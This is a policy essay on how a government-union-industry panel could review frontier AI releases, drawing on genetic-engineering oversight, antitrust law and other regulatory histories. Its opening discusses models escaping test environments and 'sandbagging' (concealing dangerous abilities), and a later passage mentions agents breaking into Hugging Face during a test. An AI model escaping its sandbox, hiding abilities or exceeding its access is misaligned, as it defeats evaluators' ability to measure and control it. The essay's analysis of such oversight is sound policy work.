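Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. Suppose evaluators run 300 long tasks and the model never tries to leave its test environment. If it did so in 1 percent of tasks, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of 300 clean runs, so the evaluators can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent. If customers ran 100,000 such tasks a day, a rate just under that would mean almost 1,000 incidents daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about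 300,000 clean runs. At 12 hours per run, with 100 running at a time, that would take about four years.

Even that calculation holds only if the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Stelling and colleagues mention that a model might be "sandbagging", or concealing a dangerous ability. Evaluators might suspect this if a little extra training raised the model's scores by a surprisingly large amount.

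The paper also describes three arguments a developer can make that a model is safe: the model lacks dangerous abilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument fails in the invented case because the model can break into networks. The developer must then rely on its safeguards, which evaluators can attack directly, or on the model's good behaviour, which short tests cannot establish with much confidence. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for preventing loss of control over their models mostly described research still to be done.

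Current tests can give a panel good reasons to refuse or restrict a model. They give weaker support for an unrestricted release, especially when the main worry is rare behaviour over long periods. A limited release with close monitoring would provide more evidence, although the first customers would bear some of the risk.

### Questioning the developer

The panel needs to hear from the people who built and tested the model as well as the managers who want to release it. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements. Homewood and colleagues point out that a release can also be a shared reward that gives a whole team a reason to keep quiet. They recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. If several engineers give the same answer in almost the same words, the company has probably prepared them, and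 the panel should ask for the underlying records.

Questioners can also be too trusting. In 1976, an inspector from the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, an expert committee similar to GMAG, visited a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University. He overlooked its lack of an airlock or shower because he knew the head of the laboratory as a colleague and respected his experience. According to Russell, the two spent most of the visit discussing smallpox research in general. In 1978, a photographer at the university caught smallpox and died.

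AI evaluators and developers also come from a small professional community, so evaluators may be too ready to trust a developer's staff. A fixed checklist would help, as would sending a public member's technical adviser on each visit. The visitors should record every missing safeguard, even if they think the staff are careful enough to work safely without it.

### Closed and open sessions

In the closed session, evaluators explain the weaknesses they found and the developer replies. In the open session, the developer describes the planned release, and outside groups say how it might affect them. Panel staff should publish a summary of the evidence at least three days before the open session, or these groups will have little specific to discuss.

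The panel may be tempted to settle everything in private and hold the open session for show. One sign of this would be a draft decision that responds to none of the points raised in public. Competitors would also learn from an open session that a release is near, which is commercially sensitive. That disclosure seems acceptable when the release is only weeks away, but the developer should not have to reveal how it trained the model.

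Public members need time to consult the groups they speak for. Wolstenholme, GMAG's first chairman, tended to wait while union members did this. His successor, William Henderson, promised scientists fewer delays and refused to give the unions that time. A 30-day review has no time for open-ended consultation. Groups could instead agree on general instructions for their representatives before any case begins, such as which risks they would never accept, and then respond to the summary within three days.

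### The draft decision and the vote

Suppose the draft allows the developer to sell the model to all customers but blocks the model from scanning computer networks unless the developer has checked the customer's identity. The draft also requires the developer to "monitor misuse carefully", but inspectors couldn't tell whether the developer had complied with that requirement.

Homewood and colleagues suggest turning vague commitments into *controls*, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, the panel could require two named employees to examine flagged sessions every day and send the inspectors a weekly log. Controls can become a box-ticking exercise, and the employees might examine the sessions badly, so the panel should also ask evaluators to misuse the model after release and see whether the company notices.

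The developer should see the draft before the vote so that it can correct factual errors, though it may also use this chance to bargain for weaker conditions. Publishing the draft with the final version would show what changed, and the developer's comments could appear alongside them.

On day 27, two of the three government members and two of the three public members vote for the revised draft. The third public member dissents because the evaluators saw only 300 long tasks, and she wants a smaller release first. The panel publishes its decision and main reasons on day 30. Removing dangerous details from the full dissent might take longer, up to the ten-day limit suggested earlier. If the full dissent would then come out after the release, the panel should at least publish her vote and a one-sentence reason on day 30.

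### Dangerous and classified findings

A panel may have several reasons to keep a finding secret. It should record which one applies, because each calls for different treatment.

| Finding | Example | Who sees the details | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secret | How the developer trained the model | Panel staff, and members with no competing interest | That the panel examined it, and any resulting condition |
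| Dangerous instructions | Prompts that defeat a safeguard against biological weapons | Cleared members and the few testers who need them | The type of weakness, and whether the developer has fixed it |
| Software flaw | A weakness the model found in widely used software | Cleared members and the software's maker | The details, once users have had time to install a repair |
| Classified intelligence | Evidence that a foreign state is trying to steal the model | Cleared members from every side | How far it affected the decision |

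Secret details would go into a separate security annex. Each passage should have a reason for secrecy and a date for reviewing that reason. The public decision should be readable without the annex and mark each claim the annex supports. A court, or an official with clearance, could then compare the two.

At least two of the three public members need security clearance. If only one had it, she might learn of a serious danger but be unable to explain it to the other two, who could outvote her. Two cleared members could block the release together.

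Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid among industry members. GMAG excluded members with a competing interest from sensitive cases, but on an AI panel nearly every industry member may work for a competitor. A retired engineer who has clearance and owns no shares in AI companies could take an industry seat for those cases.

The developer also needs enough detail to reply, which Anthropic said it did not get from the government's letter in June 2026. A panel should give the developer at least a summary of any classified evidence against its model, and let some of the developer's employees with clearance see more. If the source is too sensitive to share even with them, an independent lawyer with clearance could challenge the evidence on the developer's behalf.

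### When public members cannot explain their votes

Secrecy makes it harder for the group that nominated a public member to hold her to account, so the group may replace her for a sound decision or keep her after a bad one. She may also come to rely on the few people she can discuss the case with, most of whom work for the government or the developer.

This drawback would be greater for AI than it was for GMAG. Only a few proposals to GMAG went through the special procedure, and members could discuss the rest more freely. For frontier AI, nearly every important case might involve hacking techniques, biological risks or commercial secrets.

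A public member with a security clearance is better than none. She can question the government's claims in the closed session, and officials may prepare more carefully if they expect her questions. She can also tell the public whether she saw all the evidence she asked for, whether the secret evidence changed her vote, and whether she thinks the public summary is fair. The law should protect her right to say these things, because a government could otherwise classify her disagreement along with the evidence.

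A panel member who thinks the panel is hiding a serious danger needs a way to act. The exception that covered members of the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) is a useful starting point, but letting any member publish classified evidence would make governments reluctant to share it. A safer version would let the member take the evidence to a named outside body, such as a legislative committee with clearance, which could order the panel to reconsider the case.

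Secret evidence should also count differently for and against a release. A refusal based on secret evidence mainly burdens the developer, who can appeal, while an approval based on it exposes the public to a risk without telling them why the panel thought it acceptable. One possible rule is that an approval must rest on reasons the public can read, at least in summary. This could delay a safe model if the best evidence for its safety were a classified test. The panel could make an exception if all its public members with security clearance agreed and were willing to say so under their own names.

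## What changes when only a few developers are regulated

Britain's genetic engineering group could ask members with a competing interest to leave the room, because most members had no connection with most of the laboratories it advised. A panel for frontier AI would keep reviewing the same few companies. If those companies also hold the industry seats, an industry member will almost always be judging their own employer or a competitor.

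### How concentrated frontier development is

By early December 2026, six American AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had signed the White House accord, agreed to testing by CAISI, or both. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, also signed the accord. China has several leading developers, but few other countries have any. Fortune (2026) named Cohere, in Toronto, and Mistral, in Paris, as among the only prominent companies building large models outside the United States and China. It also cited an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the two countries hold 90 percent of the world's computing power.

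Expertise is concentrated as well, as Hatheway noted. But these estimates don't show how much computing power or talent each developer has.

Some of the companies also own stakes in others. According to *The “Safety” Cartel* in AI Central, a commentator's newsletter, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and will share its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Google has also invested in Anthropic, although the two compete. There are therefore fewer separate interests than companies.

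One advantage of regulating only a few developers is that a panel could assign a permanent team of evaluators to each. The team would remember from the last review which claims had turned out to be wrong. FINRA could not do that for its 3,000 brokerage firms.

### How often industry members would have to withdraw

Suppose five developers apply equally often, and employees of three of them hold the industry seats. Then 60 percent of applications will come from a company with a seat, and that company's employee will have to withdraw. With fifty developers and three industry seats, the figure would be 6 percent.

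The figures rise if the panel defines an interest more broadly. The table shows how often at least one industry member would have to withdraw under three rules. The middle row assumes that one seated company owns part of one company without a seat. The last row assumes that each of the fifty developers has four direct rivals, and that the seated companies and their rivals don't overlap.

| A member withdraws from | Five developers | Fifty developers |
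|---|---|---|
| The employer's applications | 60% | 6% |
| Those, and applications from companies the employer partly owns | 80% | 8% |
| The employer's applications and those of direct rivals | 100% | 30% |

The strictest rule works well in a large industry but would leave the panel with no industry members in a small one. With five developers, it would remove all three industry members from every case, because each works for either the applicant or one of its rivals. With fifty, it would remove one industry member in 30 percent of cases, and the other two could continue.

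Developers are also unlikely to apply equally often. If the three seated companies each submitted four models a year and the other two each submitted one, 12 of the 14 applications, or 86 percent, would come from a seated company. This pattern is likely because the biggest developers release the most models and have the best chance of getting seats.

### Why the remaining rivals may trade favours or obstruct

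When the applicant's employee withdraws, the two remaining industry members work for its competitors. On the nine-member panel in the earlier calculation, where approval requires five votes, the applicant's chance of approval is 66 percent if both members support it and 11 percent if both oppose it.

Each competitor has to consider that the panel will soon review its own model. Suppose that delaying a rival's model by a month is worth $30 million to a company, and that the rival's vote for the company's next model is worth $50 million. The company does better by voting for the rival's model, whatever the tests show, as long as it expects the rival to do the same in return. If the rival's model threatened to take the company's largest customers, a delay might be worth $80 million, and the company would do better to obstruct.

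An applicant without a seat has no vote to offer in return, so nothing offsets the $30 million that the seated companies would gain from a delay. Seated companies would therefore tend to review one another leniently and newcomers harshly. Both are bad for the public, because lenient reviews let risks through and harsh ones can keep out a safer competitor.

Obstruction would be hard to detect because it can look like caution. An industry member could ask for another round of tests, and many of these requests would be reasonable. Even a short delay matters. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker post hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that he called Anthropic's six-week postponement of work on its next model "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

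Companies need much less trust to trade two votes than to sustain a lasting agreement to hold back production, like the one among oil-exporting countries. Hoffman (2026) wrote in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that cutthroat competition seems "hard-coded into tech executives" and that Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of such an arrangement. She may be right that these companies are too competitive for a lasting agreement, but intense competition also makes obstruction more likely.

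A secret ballot would make favours harder to verify, but it would not work well on a panel this small. If the government and public members publish their votes, each of the two competitors can work out the other's vote from the total.

### Why a few companies organise easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often lobby more effectively than large ones. Suppose a weaker safety test would save an industry $500 million, and a campaign for it would cost $40 million. If five equal companies share the savings, each gains $100 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. With fifty companies, each gains only $10 million and would prefer to let the others pay.

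AI developers coordinate quickly. After Amodei published his first essay on slowing development in September 2026, Altman agreed within hours. When Amodei published the second on 30 November, leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits the same day, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story.

They were calling for stricter regulation, however, which doesn't fit the simplest version of Olson's argument. One explanation is that they sincerely fear what they are building. Another comes from the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applied his argument to Amodei's plan. Strict rules can keep out smaller competitors, as in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory.

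The White House accord gives Stigler's side some support. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* pointed out that the accord was weaker than what the signers had publicly demanded, and that its controls matched teams and committees the large developers already had. If Congress turned the accord into law, the signers would comply from the first day while other developers were still hiring staff. But the companies did not write the accord alone, and its weakness may reflect Trump's opposition to strict regulation more than their own wishes.

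### Experts without a stake are hard to find

In an industry with only five or six developers, nearly everyone who has recently trained a frontier model works for the applicant or a competitor. The panel then has to choose between people who know the technology but have a stake in the result and independent people whose knowledge may be a year or two out of date. With fifty developers, it could borrow an engineer from a company that sells something quite different from the applicant's product.

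Outside evaluators depend on the same companies. Hatheway wrote that METR, the best-known independent evaluator, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from the developers it works with. Other organisations often can't get full access because they lack such a relationship. An evaluator that published harsh findings about two of the five developers could lose much of the access it needs.

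Some evaluators also have a large financial interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article, reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Accenture may do the job well, but a panel could not treat it as a neutral judge of models from Anthropic or its competitors.

A legal right of access would reduce this dependence more than adding another seat to the panel would. If every developer had to give the panel's evaluators access, none could punish evaluators by refusing their next request. The panel would still need to pay well enough to compete with the developers for staff.

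### Smaller and open-model developers

The large developers cannot speak for the whole industry. Smaller companies often build on open-weight models and sell customised versions to businesses. The White House mostly left these smaller companies out when it previewed its review framework, and the coalition seeking its publication argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest companies, as Stan reported.

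David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's November plan because it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If a review cost $2 million, for example, that would be 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $10 million.

A threshold based on training compute would exempt most companies that small. The burden would fall mainly on mid-sized developers, which may cross the threshold with one model a year and have no compliance department. Lower fees and free help with the paperwork could reduce that burden. Exempting their models from the tests would be riskier, because smaller models can also be dangerous, as the same Axios story noted.

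### Big companies and weak consumers under the NRA

The National Recovery Administration (NRA) shows what can happen when a government lets large companies take the lead in writing rules for their industries. Congress authorised the programme in June 1933, during the Great Depression, to stop wages and prices from falling. Trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition", and the government approved more than 500 of them. The codes set minimum wages and maximum working hours, and many also restricted production or price-cutting. Companies that followed the codes were exempt from antitrust law.

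The NRA had separate advisory boards for industry, labour and consumers, which could comment on each draft code. But the Consumers' Advisory Board couldn't block a code, and no large consumer organisation supported it. A committee called a code authority then administered each code, usually under the control of the trade association. Fewer than one in ten of these committees had a labour member, and consumer members were even rarer.

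Large companies often had the most influence because they led the associations and could spare the staff. The steel code even gave companies votes in proportion to their sales. In 1934, a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow concluded that many codes helped big companies at the expense of small ones. Its report was hasty and one of its members dissented, but many small companies made the same complaint. By then, many businesses were ignoring the codes. The Supreme Court struck the system down in May 1935, partly because Congress had given the president too much power to make law.

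The NRA wrote rules for whole industries and did not approve products, so its record can't show how a panel would vote on an AI model. It does show that a consumer body that can only comment has little effect when companies write the first draft of the rules. That would matter if Congress turned the White House accord into law.

### Strong unions in Norway's offshore industry

Norway's offshore oil industry also has few operators. The largest, Equinor, is two-thirds state-owned and operates about 70 percent of the country's oil and gas production. But workers there have much more power than consumers had under the NRA. Since 2001, their unions have discussed risks and policy with the companies and the safety regulator in a Safety Forum.

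Workers also elect safety delegates. A delegate who believes that lives are in immediate danger, and sees no other way to remove the danger at once, can stop the work until the regulator decides whether it may continue. No member of the Forum has this power. The law protects the delegate from liability for the company's losses.

In 1980, the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized and 123 people died. No accident in Norwegian waters has killed as many offshore workers since. Unions deserve only part of the credit, because equipment, regulations and emergency training have also improved.

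The regulator has been too trusting at times. In January 2019, Norway's auditor general criticised the Petroleum Safety Authority, as it was then called, for failing to check adequately whether companies had fixed the problems its inspectors found, and for being slow to use its stronger sanctions. At Goliat, a Barents Sea platform that the auditors examined, electrical safety problems persisted after production began in 2016. Three-way cooperation did not prevent these failures, even with strong unions, which is a reason to have someone outside the arrangement inspect it. The auditors did not show that cooperation caused the failures.

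In the Norwegian system, the Forum discusses policy, the regulator alone permits operators to start production, and delegates act at the workplace when something looks dangerous. An AI panel has no equivalent of the delegates. The closest candidates are the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal, who would have the same access as employees. Access alone would not let them stop a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A law could let them halt such a test until the panel's staff had looked at it, and protect them from being sued if they turned out to be wrong.

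Employees could have the same right. Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be safely released. But their position is more complicated than that of an oil worker, who would die in an explosion. They often own shares that gain value when a model succeeds, and most have no union.

### What antitrust law allows

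American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on, even for safety. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as agreements among competitors to limit output, without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warned that a joint promise to slow development might be treated this way. Joint investment in safety research would be much easier to defend, provided each company set its own timetable.

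The risk is already real. According to *Big AI*, an opinion piece in OpEdNews, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent, SpaceXAI, on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies had colluded to slow progress.

Two Supreme Court cases are especially relevant to panels and standards bodies. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association that writes an electrical safety code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. When the association was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. The proposal lost by four votes. The steel makers argued that they were immune from antitrust liability because they were trying to influence legislation. The court disagreed, because the association was private and its members had an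 economic interest in the result.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same risk if its members used a safety standard to exclude a competitor. Safety can be a real concern in such a dispute. The steel makers, for example, claimed that plastic conduit gave off toxic fumes in fires, but that did not entitle them to pack the meeting.

*North Carolina Dental v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state agency, North Carolina's dental board. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, and only one was a consumer. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the complaints behind the letters were about low prices, and few were about harm to customers. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has no antitrust immunity unless the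 state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not work in that market.

This ruling would apply directly to a panel set up by a state such as California. The Federal Trade Commission's staff said later in 2015 that industry members could control a board without a majority of its seats if nothing passed without their consent. A state panel that worked by consensus could therefore lose its immunity even if developers held only three of nine seats.

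Congress can decide how antitrust law applies to a federal panel, so that law may restrain the panel's industry members less than it would in a private association. The law creating the panel should have its own rules against voting deals and using competitors' files, so that the public doesn't have to rely on a lawsuit years later.

### Whether developers need an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both more regulation and an exemption were sincere (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

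Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what was allowed. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thought developers already had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The limits are still uncertain because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and didn't ask for comments on new ones until February 2026.

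A panel with legal authority would make an exemption less necessary. If the government orders each developer to wait for a review, the developers don't have to agree on anything among themselves, and each can keep its release date secret from the others.

### Cohere's cartel charge and the developers' answer

On 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of trying to form "a cartel by any other name". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting a few Silicon Valley companies write them and decide how fast the technology develops.

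Gomez's main precedent was credit ratings. In 1975, the SEC recognised three rating agencies for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, but it never published criteria for others to join them. Gomez wrote that there were still only three agencies 25 years later, before their failures in the mortgage crisis. He left out four others that the SEC recognised in the meantime and that disappeared through mergers. Still, the lack of published criteria made it hard for newcomers to enter, and an AI standards body could make the same mistake when it certifies auditors.

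Cohere releases open-weight models and competes with the companies it criticised, so it could lose customers if a standards body favoured closed models. This commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, but a company at risk of exclusion is also the most likely to notice it.

The developers have not answered Gomez point by point. Two days after his essay, Altman said it was "great for our industry" to coordinate and make sure it had enough time to work safely, according to CNA. Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He preferred regulation to a private agreement because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. In November he proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει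 όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed its next model, which puts it at some disadvantage in a close race.

This partly answers the charge, since companies that ask for a binding law are not asking to govern alone, and a cartel would not normally invite outside inspectors. But a law can still exclude competitors if the largest companies supply the first draft and most of the technical advice. A tripartite panel would meet Gomez's objection only if it gave developers like his some say in its rules and published its criteria for passing a review.

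### Comparing the remedies

There are four main ways to stop a few developers from controlling the industry side.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| No vote for industry | No company can approve its own model or block a rival's | Developers still supply most of the evidence and can lobby the other members |
| Seats by firm size | Smaller developers get a say | With five or six companies, each size group has only one or two candidates |
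| Seats for customers and open-model developers | Interests that the largest developers do not share | Customers may depend on one developer, and open-model developers compete with the others |
| Outside experts in place of company staff | Nobody works for the applicant or a rival | Few qualified people are free of ties, and they may not know what a condition would cost |

Taking away industry's vote is the simplest remedy and deals directly with favours and obstruction. A developer could still overstate how long a fix would take, so the panel's own staff would have to check such claims.

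FINRA allocates seats by firm size, which suits an organization with thousands of members. In frontier AI, the group for small firms might consist of Cohere and one or two others. Each would still compete with the applicant, and the group's seat could pass back and forth between the same few people. Allocating votes in proportion to size would be worse, and critics of the steel code complained about that arrangement in the 1930s.

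Customers on the panel, such as hospitals or banks, would know what they would lose if a model were late and what would happen if it failed. But a bank that had built its systems around one developer's models would want that developer's next model approved quickly. The panel should choose customers that use several suppliers and have them withdraw from cases involving their main supplier. Open-model developers could explain how users are likely to alter a model after release, although they may want looser rules for their own kind of product.

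These changes would also reduce withdrawals. Suppose the industry side has one seat for a frontier developer, one for a customer and one for an open-model developer that seldom needs a review. If five frontier developers apply equally often, the frontier developer's employee would withdraw from 20 percent of the cases instead of the 60 percent in the first example, but would still judge a rival in the other 80 percent.

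Giving no seat to employees of frontier developers is therefore better. An engineer who has left the industry and sold any shares could take the third seat, under the same independence tests as a public member. The large developers would still provide evidence, answer questions and comment on draft conditions. Letting industry members vote on conditions, as suggested earlier, would then be safer because none of them would work for the applicant or its main competitors.

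The drawback is that some useful knowledge would reach the panel only through witnesses, who may feel less responsible for the result. The panel could partly make up for this by asking two rival developers separately whether a proposed condition is feasible, without telling them whose model it concerns. If both say the condition is easy to meet but the applicant says it is impossible, the applicant should have to show why.

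A separate check on competition would also help. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new federal agency that would require safety tests and encourage competition. Its competition staff could check before the vote whether a smaller company could meet each draft condition at a reasonable cost. They should not be able to remove a necessary safeguard just because it is expensive, but they could suggest a cheaper one that works as well, such as letting a small developer use the panel's monitoring software instead of building its own.

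## Judging whether a panel works, and when to close it

A panel with independent members and a fair voting rule may still approve dangerous models or delay safe ones, and people outside it need a way to tell whether it does. The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) is a useful case because the government narrowed the committee's role several times over 45 years and published its reasons. RAC advised the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, on genetic engineering experiments, and was the American counterpart of Britain's GMAG. It was not tripartite, since federal agencies had no vote and the rules reserved no seats for industry.

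### From laboratory safety to gene therapy

NIH set up the committee in 1974. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), the original plan gave a third of the seats to non-scientists. The plan apparently had little effect at first, since the health secretary, Joseph Califano, later ordered NIH to add non-scientists. Several scientists protested, including Paul Berg, who had organised a 1975 conference on the safety of the new technique. They feared lay members would not understand the science, according to the National Library of Medicine. Fourteen new members joined on 29 December 1978, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) counted six non-biologists among them.

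The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the NIH director, who made the decisions. NIH's guidelines covered every institution that took its money for recombinant DNA research. Private companies were exempt but often complied voluntarily. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) recounts that by 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe and the committee's work was winding down.

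Gene therapy, which treats patients by putting genes into their cells, gave RAC a new job. In 1984 NIH appointed a working group of four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two policy experts. It had no members from patient or consumer groups. Well before the first application arrived, the group had written more than 100 questions for researchers to answer. RAC then discussed each trial in public, while the FDA and the hospitals' ethics committees met in private.

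The first application, in 1988, was for a trial that would track genetically marked cells in cancer patients. Steven Rosenberg, one of the researchers, recalled in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the NIH director refused to accept a split vote. The researchers supplied more data, and RAC approved the trial by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. A lawsuit by the activist Jeremy Rifkin then delayed it for several more months. According to the Institute of Medicine, approval was also slow because the researchers were reluctant to hand over safety data they hoped to publish.

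### How RAC lost its approval role

Applications multiplied in the early 1990s, and many were alike, so RAC stopped giving the routine ones a full review. In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval to the FDA, which already had legal authority over gene therapy. Forty-one commenters opposed abolition and 20 supported it. NIH kept RAC as a forum for discussing novel trials but took away its approval role.

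Comments on that second change were almost evenly divided, with 23 in favour and 24 against. But industry supported it 11–0, while consumer groups opposed it 4–0 and patient groups 2–0, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). The counts show which side expected to gain, but they don't measure public opinion, because the commenters chose to write in.

NIH argued that two agencies were doing the same work. It also worried that people mistook its safety approval of a trial for a scientific endorsement, even when the trial was badly designed. Opponents replied that the FDA did not routinely consider ethical questions and would be free to ignore RAC's advice.

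### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Later inquiries found failures in the reporting of serious adverse events and in the FDA's sharing of information with NIH and the RAC, as well as conflicts of interest among researchers.

The reporting problem went far beyond Pennsylvania. Researchers had told NIH about only 39 of 691 serious adverse events in gene therapy trials when the rules required it, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. NIH had never seen the other 652, so nobody could look for a pattern in them. The treatment did not necessarily cause all of the events, since many of the patients were already very ill.

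Senator Bill Frist, who led a hearing in February 2000, said that federal oversight "is failing" (BioCentury, *Gene therapy under the gun*, 2000). Officials blamed staff shortages, which had made them rely on researchers' written reports instead of visiting the sites (California Healthline).

An NIH working group then proposed that a trial should start only after RAC had accepted its plan, and that RAC should formally approve novel methods, according to Progress Educational Trust's *regulating gene therapy trials*. NIH never restored RAC's approval role, but it did move RAC's public review ahead of the local committees' reviews, and in 2004 it worked with the FDA to open a database of trials and adverse events.

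### The end of the committee

RAC publicly reviewed every trial in 1992, 37 percent in 2002 and 20 percent in 2012. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether these reviews were still necessary. The institute's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) concluded that the reviews no longer offered unique benefits except in special cases. It recommended that the NIH director pick those cases, so that RAC would stop being a "self-perpetuating body" that chose its own work. NIH changed its rules accordingly in 2016. After that, only about 1 percent of trials needed RAC's review, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026).

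In April 2019 NIH ended the reviews altogether. Some commenters objected that local committees lacked the expertise to manage alone, and that gene editing had brought new unknowns. NIH (2019) replied that local committees could call in experts, and that there was too little evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research. NIH also stopped updating the database.

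NIH renamed the committee NExTRAC and asked it to discuss broad questions about new biotechnologies. In May 2025 its members learned that the government was closing it too, and they met for the last time in September.

### Whether NIH gave up oversight too early

There is a good case that RAC's role shrank because the risks did. The early fears about laboratory work turned out to be exaggerated, as they did in Britain. The FDA reviewed 840 gene therapy applications between 1996 and 2013, and the Institute of Medicine found that many of the concerns behind RAC's creation had eased. The FDA and local committees still had to clear every trial. Gelsinger's death is weaker evidence for RAC than it first appears, because RAC approved the Pennsylvania trial in 1995, while it still had that power.

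The opposite case rests partly on timing, since NIH ended RAC's approval role in 1996, only seven years after researchers treated the first patient and three years before Gelsinger died. NIH may also have misjudged the field's safety because researchers were reporting so few adverse events. Some of the 652 missing events probably happened after 1996, so it is hard to say how many were already missing when NIH made its decision.

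The 1 percent figure is also poor evidence that RAC had become unnecessary, because the 2016 rules were designed to produce a low number. One commenter told NIH that RAC's members might have chosen to review more trials if they had been allowed to.

Walters and colleagues noted that no federal body now reviews such trials in public. They proposed a presidential commission to examine any plan to edit genes that children would inherit, alongside a regulator's technical review. Walters chaired RAC's gene therapy subcommittee, so he may be attached to the model. But Gostin, who chaired the Institute of Medicine committee that recommended fewer reviews, also wants public deliberation to continue in some form, as does Finch.

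On balance, NIH had a good reason to stop reviewing routine trials but a weaker one for giving up the public forum and the database. An AI panel would likewise have three jobs: approving models, discussing them in public and collecting incident reports. A government that wants to close the panel should have to separately justify ending each one.

### Six measures for an AI panel

An outsider could judge a panel partly from figures it publishes every year. None of them is reliable alone.

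| Measure | What a bad value looks like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Applications refused or changed | Nearly every model passes exactly as submitted | Developers may have prepared well, or withdrawn weak applications before the vote |
| Dissents by side | Public members never dissent, or the same one always dissents alone | Pressure for consensus can hide disagreement |
| Decisions overruled | The agency keeps overruling the panel in the same direction | The panel may be guessing what the agency wants |
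| Recusals | None, although some members have known ties | Strict appointment rules also lead to few recusals |
| Time taken | Reviews often miss the deadline, or the largest developers' reviews finish much sooner | A developer may have caused the delay by sending evidence late |
| Serious incidents in approved models | Incidents that the panel's own test results had pointed to | Better reporting raises the count |

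A low refusal rate is the hardest of these to interpret, because a captured panel and a panel with careful applicants would both approve almost everything. One way to tell them apart is to give a second team a random sample of old files with the decisions removed. If the panel approved all 20 models in the sample and the second team would have refused six, the panel should explain why they disagree. The second team must not know what happened after release, or hindsight will make its judgement look better than it is.

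A panel can inflate its count of changed applications more easily than its count of refusals. It could ask every developer to reword a user guide and then report that it had changed every application, so only changes that affect what the model can do or who can use it should count.

The meaning of a dissent depends on the voting rule. If approval requires a majority of the three public members, no approval can have more than one public dissent, so a rate of public dissent that looks low may be close to the highest possible. A unanimous vote may also mean little. RAC voted 13–0 in 1988, but only after the director had refused to accept a divided vote.

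The count of overruled decisions leaves out every case the panel never saw, such as the many drugs the FDA no longer refers to its committees. A panel should therefore publish the share of eligible models that reached it. The equivalent figure for RAC would have shown the decline long before 2019.

The panel should record how long each review takes and, for any delay, whether it was waiting for the developer or the developer was waiting for it. Rosenberg's account and the Institute of Medicine's give quite different impressions of who was responsible for the delay in 1988, and a count of days would not settle the question. The panel should also report its slowest cases alongside the median, since an average of 30 days could hide one model that was held up for six months.

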